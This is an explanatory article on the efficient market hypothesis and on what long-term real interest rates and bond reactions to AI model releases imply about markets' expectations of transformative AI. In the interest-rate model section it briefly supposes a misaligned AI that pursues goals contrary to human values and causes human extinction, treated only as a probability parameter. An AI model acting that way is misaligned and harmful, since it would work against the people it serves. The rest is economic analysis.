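# The efficient market hypothesis in AI forecasting and arguments about superintelligence

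## What does it mean for a market to be efficient?

The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) is the claim that asset prices fully reflect available information, so nobody can expect to earn unusual returns by trading on it. Competition is supposed to bring this about. If traders learn that a share will be worth more than it costs today, they buy it, which pushes the price up until the share is no longer underpriced. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* says this requires competing traders, fairly free entry and cheap information. The idea grew out of statistical work on share prices in the 1950s and 1960s. It is the main argument for index funds, which buy a whole market instead of trying to pick winners.

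Writers on AI have used the efficient market hypothesis for three purposes. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish treat long-term interest rates as a market forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, begins with efficient markets in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* and asks when one person can know better than an institution. Arbital, a reference site on mathematics and AI safety that Yudkowsky helped to found, defines superintelligence partly by analogy with an efficient price. All three uses depend on a technical meaning of "efficient" that is much narrower than the everyday one.

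### Three sets of information

The University of Chicago economist Eugene Fama, in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), gave the hypothesis its standard form. He thought "fully reflect" too vague to test, so he restated it in terms of expected returns. Write Φ for some set of information available today, r for a share's return over the next period, and r* for the normal return on a share that risky. The excess return is z = r − r*, and the market is efficient with respect to Φ if

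E(z | Φ) = 0.

In words, no trading rule that uses only the information in Φ beats the normal return on average. The strength of the claim depends on what information Φ includes.

In the weak form, Φ contains only past prices, so a chart of last year's prices doesn't help a trader. Fama's evidence included the 30 Dow Jones stocks from about 1957 to 1962, where the correlation between one day's price change and the next averaged 0.026. One family of trading rules was to buy a stock after a small rise, then sell it and bet on a fall after a small drop. With triggers of around 1 percent, these rules beat simply holding the shares before fees. But they required so many trades that a clearing fee of about 0.1 percent per round trip, which even members of the exchange had to pay, eliminated the advantage.

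The semi-strong form adds everything that is obviously public, such as annual earnings or the announcement of a stock split. Fama and three co-authors had studied 940 splits on the New York Stock Exchange between 1927 and 1959. In 672 cases the company went on to raise its dividend faster than the market average. Even so, the shares earned no unusual return on average after the month of the split, because the price already contained a correct average forecast of future dividends.

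In the strong form, Φ also contains private information. The exchange's specialists, dealers who kept the order book for a share, could see unfilled limit orders (standing instructions to trade at a set price), and under the strong form they could not profit from that knowledge. Fama reported that they did profit from it, and that company officers sometimes had valuable private knowledge too. He had never expected the strong form to be literally true. The more surprising result was how few other people had an edge. Michael Jensen examined 115 mutual funds over 1955–64 and found that their investors ended the decade with about 15 percent less, on average, than they would have had from an equally risky mix of the market portfolio and a riskless asset. Once Jensen added the funds' expenses back in, they roughly matched that mix.

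Fama no longer likes the three labels. He told the interviewer Joseph Walker, in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, that they described kinds of test rather than kinds of market. He now prefers to ask "who is it efficient for?" His answer is almost everybody, except insiders and a very small fraction of professionals.

### Wrong prices and predictable errors

Suppose a company's only asset is a drug in its final trial. A share will be worth $100 if the drug works and nothing if it fails, and the best available estimate gives it an 80 percent chance of working. Ignoring interest and risk, the efficient price is $80. That price will turn out to be either $20 too low or $80 too high. A trader who predicts a rise and buys will be right four times in five but make nothing on average, since 0.8 × $20 equals 0.2 × $80. An error is evidence of inefficiency only if someone could have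 predicted its average size and direction.

Fama applied the same reasoning to real prices. Large daily price changes tend to be followed by other large changes, which suggests that traders often misjudge important news at first. But the later changes are upward about as often as downward, so the first reaction is sometimes too big and sometimes too small, with no consistent bias that a trader could exploit.

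A single large pricing miss is weak evidence that a market is inefficient, but a long series of misses in the same direction is much stronger evidence. If nobody knows much about an asset's prospects, its price can be efficient even though an observer can learn very little from it.

### The joint hypothesis problem

The definition above does not specify how to determine r*, the normal return. Calling a return excessive requires a model of what the normal return would have been, so every test of market efficiency is also a test of that model. This is the joint hypothesis problem. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* illustrates it with the Capital Asset Pricing Model (CAPM), in which a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the market as a whole. If the CAPM implies 7 percent a year for some group of shares, and they have earned 10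 percent for decades, the returns alone cannot show whether investors kept underpricing the shares or whether 10 percent was the fair reward for a risk that the CAPM leaves out.

Economists have had this argument about "value" stocks, which are cheap relative to measures such as the company's book value and have earned more than the CAPM predicts. Fama and Kenneth French concluded that the model left out a risk, which they linked to companies in distress. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), thought that investors had mistakenly assumed fast-growing companies would keep growing fast. More data helps only slowly, and Fama told Walker that testing a pricing model takes a lifetime of data.

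The same problem arises when using a market price as a forecast. Inferring what investors believe from the price requires a model of how beliefs affect prices, and any error in the model carries over to the forecast.

### Why informed traders leave some errors alone

Even in theory, prices can't be perfectly efficient if information costs money. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made this argument in 1980 in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If prices already revealed everything, nobody who paid for research could earn the money back, so everyone would stop paying. But then prices would reveal nothing, and research would become profitable again.

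In their model, traders may pay a cost c to learn something about a risky asset, while random variation in the asset's supply blurs the price for those who don't pay. Traders keep switching until both groups do equally well. Where some pay and others don't, the result reduces to

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and what the informed traders know, a is traders' aversion to risk, and n measures the quality of the information. The left-hand side is the share of the informed traders' knowledge that the price fails to convey. It grows when research is expensive, when the research isn't very good, and when traders are timid. So one should expect prices to be most informative about questions that are cheap to investigate well, which a forecast of an unprecedented technology several decades off is not.

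Grossman and Stiglitz's problem concerns finding a pricing error, while Shleifer and Vishny look at what happens to a trader who has already found one. Their example uses two identical contracts to deliver German government bonds, one trading in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks as security. If both prices go to 242,500, the trader collects 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first climbs to 250,000, the trader must pay another 5,000 marks at once, even though the wider gap makes the bet more attractive. A trader without the cash has to close the position at a loss.

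Most such traders also manage other people's money. Their clients see a loss, can't tell bad luck from bad judgment, and withdraw. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of American bank shares in 1990–91. Many funds bought the shares as they fell, lost most of their clients' money as the shares fell further, and had to sell before the recovery. A manager who fears this will bet less from the start. The costs, risks and constraints that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price are called limits to arbitrage. They are most severe where a wrong price may last for years.

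The evidence fits that pattern fairly well. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2013* (2013), which announced a prize shared by Fama, Lars Peter Hansen and Robert Shiller, says that nobody can predict stock and bond prices over the next few days or weeks, but that their broad course over three to five years is quite foreseeable. Fama concedes a short-run exception, which is that shares that have just risen tend to keep rising for a little while. Paul Samuelson thought that the relative prices of individual shares were largely efficient, but that the level of the whole stock market could drift away from fundamental values in long waves.

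Jung and Shiller (2002), in *One Simple Test of Samuelson's Dictum for the Stock Market*, tested this on the 49 US companies with unbroken records from 1926 to 2001. If prices are sensible forecasts, a share that is expensive relative to its dividend should later have faster dividend growth. Over ten-year spans, the relationship had the right sign for 42 of the 49 companies, though it was statistically significant for only 20. When Jung and Shiller combined the companies into one portfolio, the relationship had the wrong sign. The sample is small and includes only companies that survived the whole period. The test also assumes that investors always demand the same return, so the joint hypothesis problem applies here too: rational investors who want higher returns in frightening times could produce the same long swings in prices. Still, the case for efficiency is clearly strongest for the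 short-run, relative prices of heavily traded assets, and weakest for long-run price levels.

### Bonds and real interest rates

The argument about AI timelines depends on long-term interest rates, which are long-run price levels of this kind. A bond is a promise of fixed future payments. Its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures. Since the payments never change, a buyer who pays less earns more, so price and yield move in opposite directions.

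A bond that pays $100 in ten years and nothing before then yields 2 percent a year at a price of $82. If lenders demand 4 percent instead, the price falls to about $68. For a payment thirty years away, the same change in yield lowers the price from $55 to $31, a loss of 44 percent. Someone who expects long-term yields to rise can therefore profit by short-selling long bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them, and buying them back later at the lower price.

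Ordinary bonds pay a nominal interest rate, which isn't adjusted for inflation. A lender who earns 5 percent while consumer prices rise by 3 percent can buy only about 2 percent more at the end of the year, so the real interest rate is about 2 percent. Nobody knows an ordinary bond's real return in advance, because it depends on future inflation. Inflation-linked bonds solve this by scaling their payments with a consumer price index. The US government's are called TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), and a TIPS yield of 2 percent means 2 percent a year on top of whatever inflation turns out to be.

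Even a real yield combines the short-term rates that investors expect over the bond's life with a premium, positive or negative, for the risks of holding it, so it isn't a pure forecast. Richard Roll faced this problem in work on US Treasury bills that Fama reviewed. Researchers studying shares could assume a constant normal return without much harm, but Roll had to test efficiency together with three rival theories of how expected rates behave. The two theories that allowed for a premium fitted the data better than the one that set it to zero.

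### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

Yudkowsky uses different terms for seeing that a price is wrong and making money from it. His example of an efficient price is Microsoft's share price, which is neither too high nor too low relative to anything an ordinary person could know. Anyone who thought it was too high could short-sell the stock, and if enough people did, the price would fall.

Houses are different because nobody can short-sell a particular house. Yudkowsky imagines a boom town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers convinced that prices only go up, and 10,000 fund managers who can see a crash coming. The optimists bid against one another until half of them drop out. The fund managers can refuse to buy, but they can't push the price down, so it stays too high. A house priced far too low would sell quickly, because any of them could buy it. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable,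 meaning that its prices may be wrong but you can't profit from the error. Foolish buyers can still easily lose money in it.

Fees and rules can also keep a price gap open by leaving traders little profit from closing it. For example, during the 2016 US presidential election, the betting site PredictIt at one point priced Hillary Clinton's chances at 60 percent while the larger Betfair priced them at 80 percent. Yudkowsky looked into buying on PredictIt. With an $850 limit per contract, he put his expected gain at not much more than $30 after income tax, a 10 percent fee on profits and a 5 percent fee on withdrawals.

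His third word, "adequate", applies to systems that may have no prices. Medical treatments differ in cost-effectiveness by orders of magnitude, so medicine is far from efficient. It might still be adequate at a price of ten dollars per life, meaning that there is no well-known, unused way to save ten thousand lives at that price. A system can easily be both inadequate and inexploitable when the people in it compete hard for something other than lives saved. *Inadequate Equilibria* is largely about such cases.

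Yudkowsky also insists that efficiency is relative to an observer. A price is efficient relative to you if you can't predict its average change. The same price may be inefficient relative to a company insider or the best hedge fund, and no economist believes that today's markets are efficient relative to a superintelligence. Fama raised a similar question about whom the market is efficient for. He counted "keener insight" into public facts as a kind of special information, so an observer can have an advantage without knowing anything secret. People who expect transformative AI soon usually claim this kind of advantage over bond traders. The fund managers Jensen studied were also paid for such insight, and as a group they didn't earn back their costs.

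## What do real interest rates say about when transformative AI will arrive?

In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that bond markets did not expect transformative AI soon. They reasoned that people have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer in twenty years, when an extra dollar will matter less to them, or if they expect to be dead by then. If investors expected AI to bring either outcome, they would lend less, and borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates. But long-term real rates were low. The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7 percent over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 percent. In autumn 2021 the UK sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4 percent.

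Real interest rates should rise whether AI goes well or badly, but share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, so fear of it pushes prices down, while hope of an AI boom may push them up. Even the boom has an unclear effect, since higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits. The company that builds transformative AI may also be privately held, or a government may take its profits.

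### The Ramsey rule

The standard formula linking interest rates to growth is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ is time discounting, which covers both impatience and the risk of death. The preference parameter σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With σ = 1, someone who is twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. (The authors' later paper defines σ the other way up, so it has 1/σ in this formula.)

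Suppose ρ = 1 percent and σ = 1. If people expect to be 2 percent richer next year, a dollar then is worth about 2 percent less to them than a dollar now, plus another 1 percent less because they are impatient. They will lend only if they earn about 3 percent. If they expect growth of 30 percent, they need to earn 31 percent. Chow and colleagues use 30 percent yearly growth as their benchmark for transformative AI that goes well. In the data they examined, real rates had never gone above 5 percent.

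A higher risk of extinction raises ρ, and so raises the real interest rate. If everyone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that humanity will die out next year, and that incomes will otherwise stay the same, someone who lends $10 today needs a promise of $20 next year to break even on average. That is a real interest rate of 100 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 1 percent adds about one percentage point to the rate.

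The rule is meant for long horizons. Over a year or two, causation often runs the other way, because a central bank that raises interest rates slows growth.

### A model with an uncertain arrival date

Investors don't know when transformative AI will come, so Chow and colleagues built a model in which it has some probability of arriving each year. For their baseline they used the 2022 forecast of Ajeya Cotra, who estimates how much computation the human brain performs and when computers will match it. Her median date was 2040. Smoothed out, her forecast gives a 2 percent yearly chance until 2030, 3 percent through 2036 and 4 percent through 2052. In the model, the economy grows at 1.8 percent a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15 percent chance that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals contrary to human values, and causes extinction. Otherwise growth jumps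 to 30 percent a year.

The model gives a real interest rate of 2.8 percent with no prospect of transformative AI, and a 30-year rate of 5.9 percent with Cotra's probabilities. The actual rate was 1.6 percent, below both. Chow and colleagues acknowledged that models this simple tend to predict rates that are too high, partly because they leave out saving against bad luck. They therefore put more weight on the difference of about three points between the model's two rates. When they added a 20 percent chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053, the rise was still 2.1 points.

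The size of the rise depends heavily on the timeline. The middle column below is the average yearly chance of arrival implied by each set of assumptions.

| Assumed timeline | Average yearly chance over 30 years | Rise in the model's 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent by 2043 | 0.6 percent | 0.5 points |
| 20 percent by 2043 | 1.2 percent | 1.1 points |
| 45 percent by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.3 percent | 3.1 points |
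| 50 percent by 2032 | 6.7 percent | 6.5 points |
| 50 percent by 2027 | 12.9 percent | 13.0 points |

The chance of misalignment has little effect on the predicted real interest rate. On Cotra's timeline, increasing that chance from zero to 100 percent raises the rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

### A rule of thumb

The last two columns of the table are close because extinction and an AI boom both make distant payments worth little. A bond that makes a single payment of $100 in 30 years is worthless if AI has killed everyone by then. If AI instead started a boom ten years before the payment, people will be about 14 times richer when the bond pays out, and with σ = 1 an extra dollar will matter to them about a fourteenth as much. As an approximation, the payment can be treated as worth nothing in both cases.

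Investors then value the bond only for the futures in which transformative AI hasn't arrived. Let S be the probability of those futures, and let y₀ be the yield if nobody expected transformative AI at all. The bond's price is S times what it would otherwise be, so its yield y satisfies

1 + y = (1 + y₀) / S^(1/30).

If the chance of arrival is p in every year, then S = (1 − p)^30, and the formula becomes 1 + y = (1 + y₀) / (1 − p). For small p, y ≈ y₀ + p, so **the 30-year real rate rises by roughly the average yearly probability of arrival**. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, derive a more general version, in which a bond's yield depends on the probability of reaching some date after which financial assets no longer matter to anyone. The yield is the same whether that date brings extinction or limitless wealth.

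The formula is exact when arrival always means extinction. Cotra's probabilities make S about 0.37, which gives a yield of 6.3 percent, the same as the model's figure for certain misalignment. The model's 5.8 percent for certain alignment is a little lower because some booms begin shortly before the bond matures, so people still have a use for the money it pays.

By the same rule, an extra percentage point on the 30-year rate corresponds to a 1 percent chance each year that transformative AI arrives, or about 26 percent over 30 years. A widespread belief in very short timelines should therefore be obvious in bond yields. A 26 percent chance over 30 years would be much easier to miss, because wars, recessions and central banks regularly move long-term rates by a point.

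### Do real rates follow growth?

The theory is only useful if actual interest rates behave this way. Chow and colleagues compared the yields on inflation-linked bonds with economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years, using all the data available for the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. Taken at face value, this relationship implies that the US 10-year real rate of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 corresponded to growth of 2.6 percent a year over the next decade. They found a similar pattern across 39 countries using interest rates and growth that were not adjusted for inflation, but considered this weaker evidence.

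The inflation-linked data contain less information than the number of points on the charts suggests. The US series begins in 1999, so by 2022 it covered only two full, non-overlapping decades. The four economies also tend to speed up and slow down together. Populations were aging over the same period, which may have lowered both growth and interest rates without one affecting the other.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which grew out of the post, uses surveys of professional forecasters' ten-year expectations of growth and inflation for 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. The relationship was positive in every version of the test, but changes in expected growth accounted for only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in changes in real rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish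 conclude that "much else" is going on. They had also planned to use patent announcements to test whether growth expectations cause rates to rise, but that section of the 2023 paper contains only the words "In progress."

According to Andrews and Farboodi, the paper's June 2026 version again finds that real rates are positively correlated with both expected and actual growth. Earlier researchers, who used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a modest or even negative relationship.

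This is reasonable evidence that growth expectations affect real rates somewhat, but much weaker evidence about how large the effect would be in an AI boom. To exclude noisy periods, Chow and colleagues dropped cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys, although they say the results keep the same sign with those cases included. The argument about AI extends the relationship to a jump of 28 percentage points in expected growth. If σ is close to 0.5 rather than 1, growth of 30 percent implies a real rate of about 16 percent instead of 31. That is still far above any rate in the data, so the argument against very short timelines holds even if the estimate of σ is wrong by a fairly large amount.

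### Do people save less when they expect to die?

Nobody has a good historical measure of extinction risk, so there is less evidence for the other half of the theory. The best evidence concerns individuals. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and lengthened life expectancy there, people saved more and spent more on education. In a separate experiment, Malawians who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them the real figure. In a study of Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

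These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. They are weaker evidence about interest rates, as Chow and colleagues point out, because lower saving by some individuals need not change the rate for a whole economy. People who expect to die but expect their children to survive may also save for them, a motive that extinction would remove.

The Cold War offers a closer parallel, but the evidence is inconsistent. The 2023 post cites a few papers finding that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. The paper published later that year describes a positive correlation between fear of nuclear war and saving in US data, but a negative one across 19 rich countries. Nuclear war might also leave survivors who would benefit from savings, so even consistent results would be hard to apply to extinction.

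### Long timelines or a mispriced market

Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for the low rates of 2022. Investors might have correctly concluded from the available evidence that transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, in which case people with shorter timelines should move toward the market's view. Or the market might have been badly wrong, and anyone who could see this had a chance to profit when rates eventually rose.

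They leaned toward trusting the market, but called their argument one of several models a forecaster should use. They liked that it offered an outside view, a forecast that doesn't depend on a detailed account of how AI will develop. They also cited some impressive examples of market foresight. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices seemed to point to the responsible contractor before any definitive information was public. In the 1950s, the economist Armen Alchian worked out that hydrogen bombs used lithium by noticing that lithium producers' shares had soared.

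But these examples are quite unlike a forecast of transformative AI, because in both cases the facts already existed and some people probably knew them or could work them out. Chow and colleagues listed tests of how well markets forecast over long horizons as future work. The joint hypothesis problem also applies, since a low rate could mean that investors don't expect transformative AI or that the model linking their beliefs to rates is wrong.

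### Are real rates still low?

Real rates have risen a lot since the post appeared. The 30-year real rate averaged −0.14 percent in January 2022, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, the official series for inflation-indexed bonds. The monthly average reached 1.40 percent that December, 2.48 percent in October 2023 and 2.73 percent in May 2026, the highest since the series began in 2010. More recent daily figures from the Federal Reserve are between 2.96 and 3.03 percent. The 10-year real rate then kept rising, from 2.40 percent in August 2026 to 2.78 percent in October, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, so the 30-year rate was probably above 3 percent by autumn.

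The premise that rates are low has weakened considerably. What a 3 percent rate implies about AI depends on what the rate would be if nobody expected transformative AI, and that baseline can't be observed. If the baseline is the model's 2.8 percent, the rule of thumb gives a yearly chance of 0.2 percent, or about 6 percent over 30 years. If the baseline is the 1.6 percent of late 2022, and the whole increase since then reflects AI, the yearly chance is 1.4 percent, or about 34 percent over 30 years. Both baselines are defensible, though the second may already include some expectation of AI.

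### Why have they risen?

Much of the early increase had little to do with AI. Chow and colleagues attributed the two-percentage-point rise during 2022 mainly to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin still thought that monetary policy and the fight against inflation probably explained the rise since the pandemic. Inflation can't explain it directly, because real yields already exclude expected inflation. Ordinary 30-year Treasury bonds yielded 5.27 percent on August 21, 2026, according to FRED. Subtracting the real yield of about 3 percent leaves only a little over 2 percent for expected inflation and the risk of being wrong about it.

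Government deficits may also have raised real rates, since a government that borrows more competes with everyone else for savings. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested several explanations for the rise in the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates put that rise at about one percentage point since 2020. They took four daily estimates based on bond prices and added up the changes in the three days around each piece of relevant news. News about deficits accounted for about 20 percent of the rise. The days around Federal Reserve meetings accounted for none of it, which counts against Halperin's explanation, although investors may have reacted to inflation figures before the meetings. The estimates fell around major AI releases.

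Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. They also warn that their sample is short and that they may have picked the wrong events. Their method would miss a gradual change in investors' expectations between the dates on their list. The 30-year real yield rose by almost three points between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025, while the natural rate rose by about one. This suggests that a good part of the increase was extra compensation for the risk of holding long bonds, which isn't a forecast of growth or extinction.

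AI companies' own borrowing is probably pushing rates up as well. Halperin cited a Meta bond issue of around $27 billion. According to *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), yearly capital spending by the five biggest investors in AI data centers is on course to rise from $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $1 trillion by 2027. Total private investment in the US is about $5.5 trillion. It has stayed roughly flat as a share of the economy since 2018 because housing investment has fallen, so any upward pressure on rates from data centers has so far been at least partly offset. AI companies' borrowing is also poor evidence of what bond investors believe, since a company can bid up interest rates to build data centers while its lenders expect ordinary growth.

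The remaining candidate is that people expect to be richer, which is the explanation Chow and colleagues care about. The US personal saving rate is near a historic low, as their theory predicts. But Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich he doubted many households connect a richer economy with their own future income. He thought AI was raising spending through the stock market instead. The S&P 500 rose about 80 percent between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and late July 2026, and people spend roughly three cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth.

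Even if investors now expect faster growth, they may not expect it to be transformative. With σ = 1, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 3 percent would raise real rates by one percentage point. Real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, though the economics writer Matthew Klein notes that they started from a higher level than today's. Policymakers disagree about the direction of the effect this time. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold down inflation, which would leave room for lower rates.

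In 2026, Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the 30-year real rate, then 2.75 percent, was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He said it would be hard to infer even 5 percent growth from interest rates, although that would beat the boom of the late 1990s. He did think rates ruled out an acceleration to something like 30 percent growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps the next twenty, but he considered it quite possible later. The rule of thumb supports roughly the same division. If investors came to see a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years, the 30-year rate should rise by six or seven points, and it has not risen by nearly that much. A 20 percent chance within twenty years would add only about one point, less than the rise since 2022 that economists are still struggling to explain.

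## Could the market expect transformative AI without high rates, and can a dissenter profit?

Inferring a forecast of transformative AI from interest rates requires two assumptions. People who expect transformative AI must want to save less, and investors who think rates are too low must be able to profit from trades that push them up. If the first assumption fails, investors could already expect transformative AI while rates stay low. If the second fails, rates could stay too low even though some investors know it.

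### Would people really save less?

The Ramsey rule assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. This may not hold if growth brings new kinds of goods, a possibility the economist Philip Trammell has modeled. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes a version of the argument from Nicholas Decker, who points out that televisions have become much better as well as cheaper. If goods keep their prices but improve greatly, a dollar will buy more enjoyment later than now, so people may want to save more. Someone ten times richer than today might have little use for more furniture but still value extra money highly if $1 million bought another decade of healthy life.

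To see how strong this effect would have to be, suppose that new goods raise the value of an extra dollar by a fraction a each year, for a given level of spending. The Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + σg − a.

With ρ = 1 percent, σ = 1 and growth of 30 percent, a must be 28 percent to keep the real rate at 3 percent. If a is 10 percent, the rate is still 21 percent. So new goods could easily keep real rates from rising during a modest acceleration, but in a full AI boom they would have to cancel nearly all of growth's usual effect on rates. They don't affect the extinction half of the argument.

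A separate objection to that half is that people might not bother to spend their savings before a feared extinction. Suppose a household has $2 million to spend over 50 years, earns no interest, and learns that the world has a 50 percent chance of ending in five years. With σ = 1, its best plan is to spend about $73,000 a year for the first five years and $36,000 a year after that, instead of a steady $40,000. If everyone changed their saving this much, interest rates would rise sharply. But the new plan benefits the household only as much as a 3 percent increase in yearly spending would. Many people might reasonably ignore so small a benefit, especially if they doubt the forecast.

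### What if only a few people get rich?

Chow and colleagues considered the possibility that AI would enrich only a small elite, leaving everyone else with reason to save. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so the elite's wish to spend early would outweigh everyone else's wish to save. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30 percent a year without most people benefiting.

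The economist Caleb Maresca has built a model in which this reply fails. Growth in the model rises from 2 percent to 11 percent while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract of his 2026 paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. The extra return investors expect from shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. Bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

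Andrews and Farboodi explain how the market could expect transformative AI without high interest rates. AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few shares and expect AI to reduce their wages. In the Ramsey rule, g is then the growth of their own consumption, not the economy's. If they expect their consumption to fall 2 percent a year, and ρ = 1 percent and σ = 1, they will accept a real rate of −1 percent.

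A year earlier, Maresca (2025) reached nearly the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. Maresca assumed that AI would replace all human labor, and that each household's share of the AI labor would depend on how much capital it owned when the technology arrived. In the baseline, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labor. Capital therefore earns its normal return plus a claim on future wages, while a bond earns only interest, so nobody will lend unless the interest rate is high enough to make up for the lost claim.

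The one-year rate in this model is 9.85 percent with Cotra's timeline and 16.34 percent with a shorter timeline from the forecasting site Metaculus. Without the race for AI labor, both are about 3 percent. The households are identical, so they all save more and none of them gets ahead. They initially save around 80 percent of output, which Maresca admits is extreme.

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about who sets bond prices and what else those people can own. In the 2025 model, every household shares in the boom and can buy the capital that wins AI labor, so bonds have to compete with that capital. In the 2026 model, the people who set bond prices miss out on the gains and want safe savings. Chow and colleagues' reply about the elite works only if people who expect to get rich borrow or sell their bonds to spend early. It is much weaker if they mainly hold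 shares and leave the bond market to people who expect to lose. Low rates are therefore weak evidence against a very unequal AI boom, but better evidence against a widespread belief in extinction, because extinction would make everyone's savings worthless.

### How bonds react to new AI models

Measuring how bond yields change around AI news avoids having to guess what rates would be without AI. Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, long-term Treasury yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. The declines began 10 to 15 trading days before release, perhaps because outside experts often had early access.

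Many other events move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. In a window from 15 trading days before release to 15 after, a result this extreme would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds they tested. With 30 days on each side, the figure rose to 13 percent. A second test, which shifted the yield data in time and had to leave out the latest releases, gave 8 and 15 percent for the same two windows.

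Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases using Metaculus forecasts of when general AI would arrive. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the median forecast moved earlier, and did not change significantly around the other 13. For the 17 "good news" releases, the main test gave p-values of 0.007 for the shorter window and 0.04 for the longer one. Dropping any two or three releases did not change the direction of the effect, but some of those omissions made it statistically insignificant.

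This is moderately good evidence that bond investors respond to AI progress, but the response is in the opposite direction to the one the simple theory predicts. In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, the average release lowered expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points. The second figure adds up to 2.9 points over 30 releases, so investors would have needed to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9 percent, or about 59 percent over 30 years. By the rule of thumb, the 30-year real rate at the end of 2022 would then have been below zero without AI. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the implied changes surprisingly large.

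A changing chance of extinction or abundance also can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds with the same maturity would both be worthless after either outcome, so their relative price should depend only on futures in which neither happens. But that relative price also moved at longer maturities.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations, including Maresca's 2026 mechanism. Another is that AI makes wealthy people richer, and they save much of the gain. A third is that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer, but the cost of insuring against a US default showed no clear response. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, PIMCO, which manages bond funds, attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to a smaller premium for holding long bonds. That premium can shrink without any change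 in expected growth.

None of these explanations clearly accounts for why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the "bad news" releases were mildly encouraging. Around those 13 releases, the Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examined 47 models, including 23 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around the open ones, so the combined effect was close to zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved AI forecasts earlier and those that moved them later.

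Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about how soon it will arrive. That would fit a theory like Maresca's. But in some tests, the rise around open releases was harder to distinguish from the general trend. Both papers also rely on three years of data in which interest rates moved a lot for other reasons.

The event studies make it harder to infer an AI timeline from the level of interest rates. An earlier draft of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and a blogger who linked to it answered the title's question with "No". The July 2026 version also reports falling yields but concludes that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

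### Would a correct bet pay off in time?

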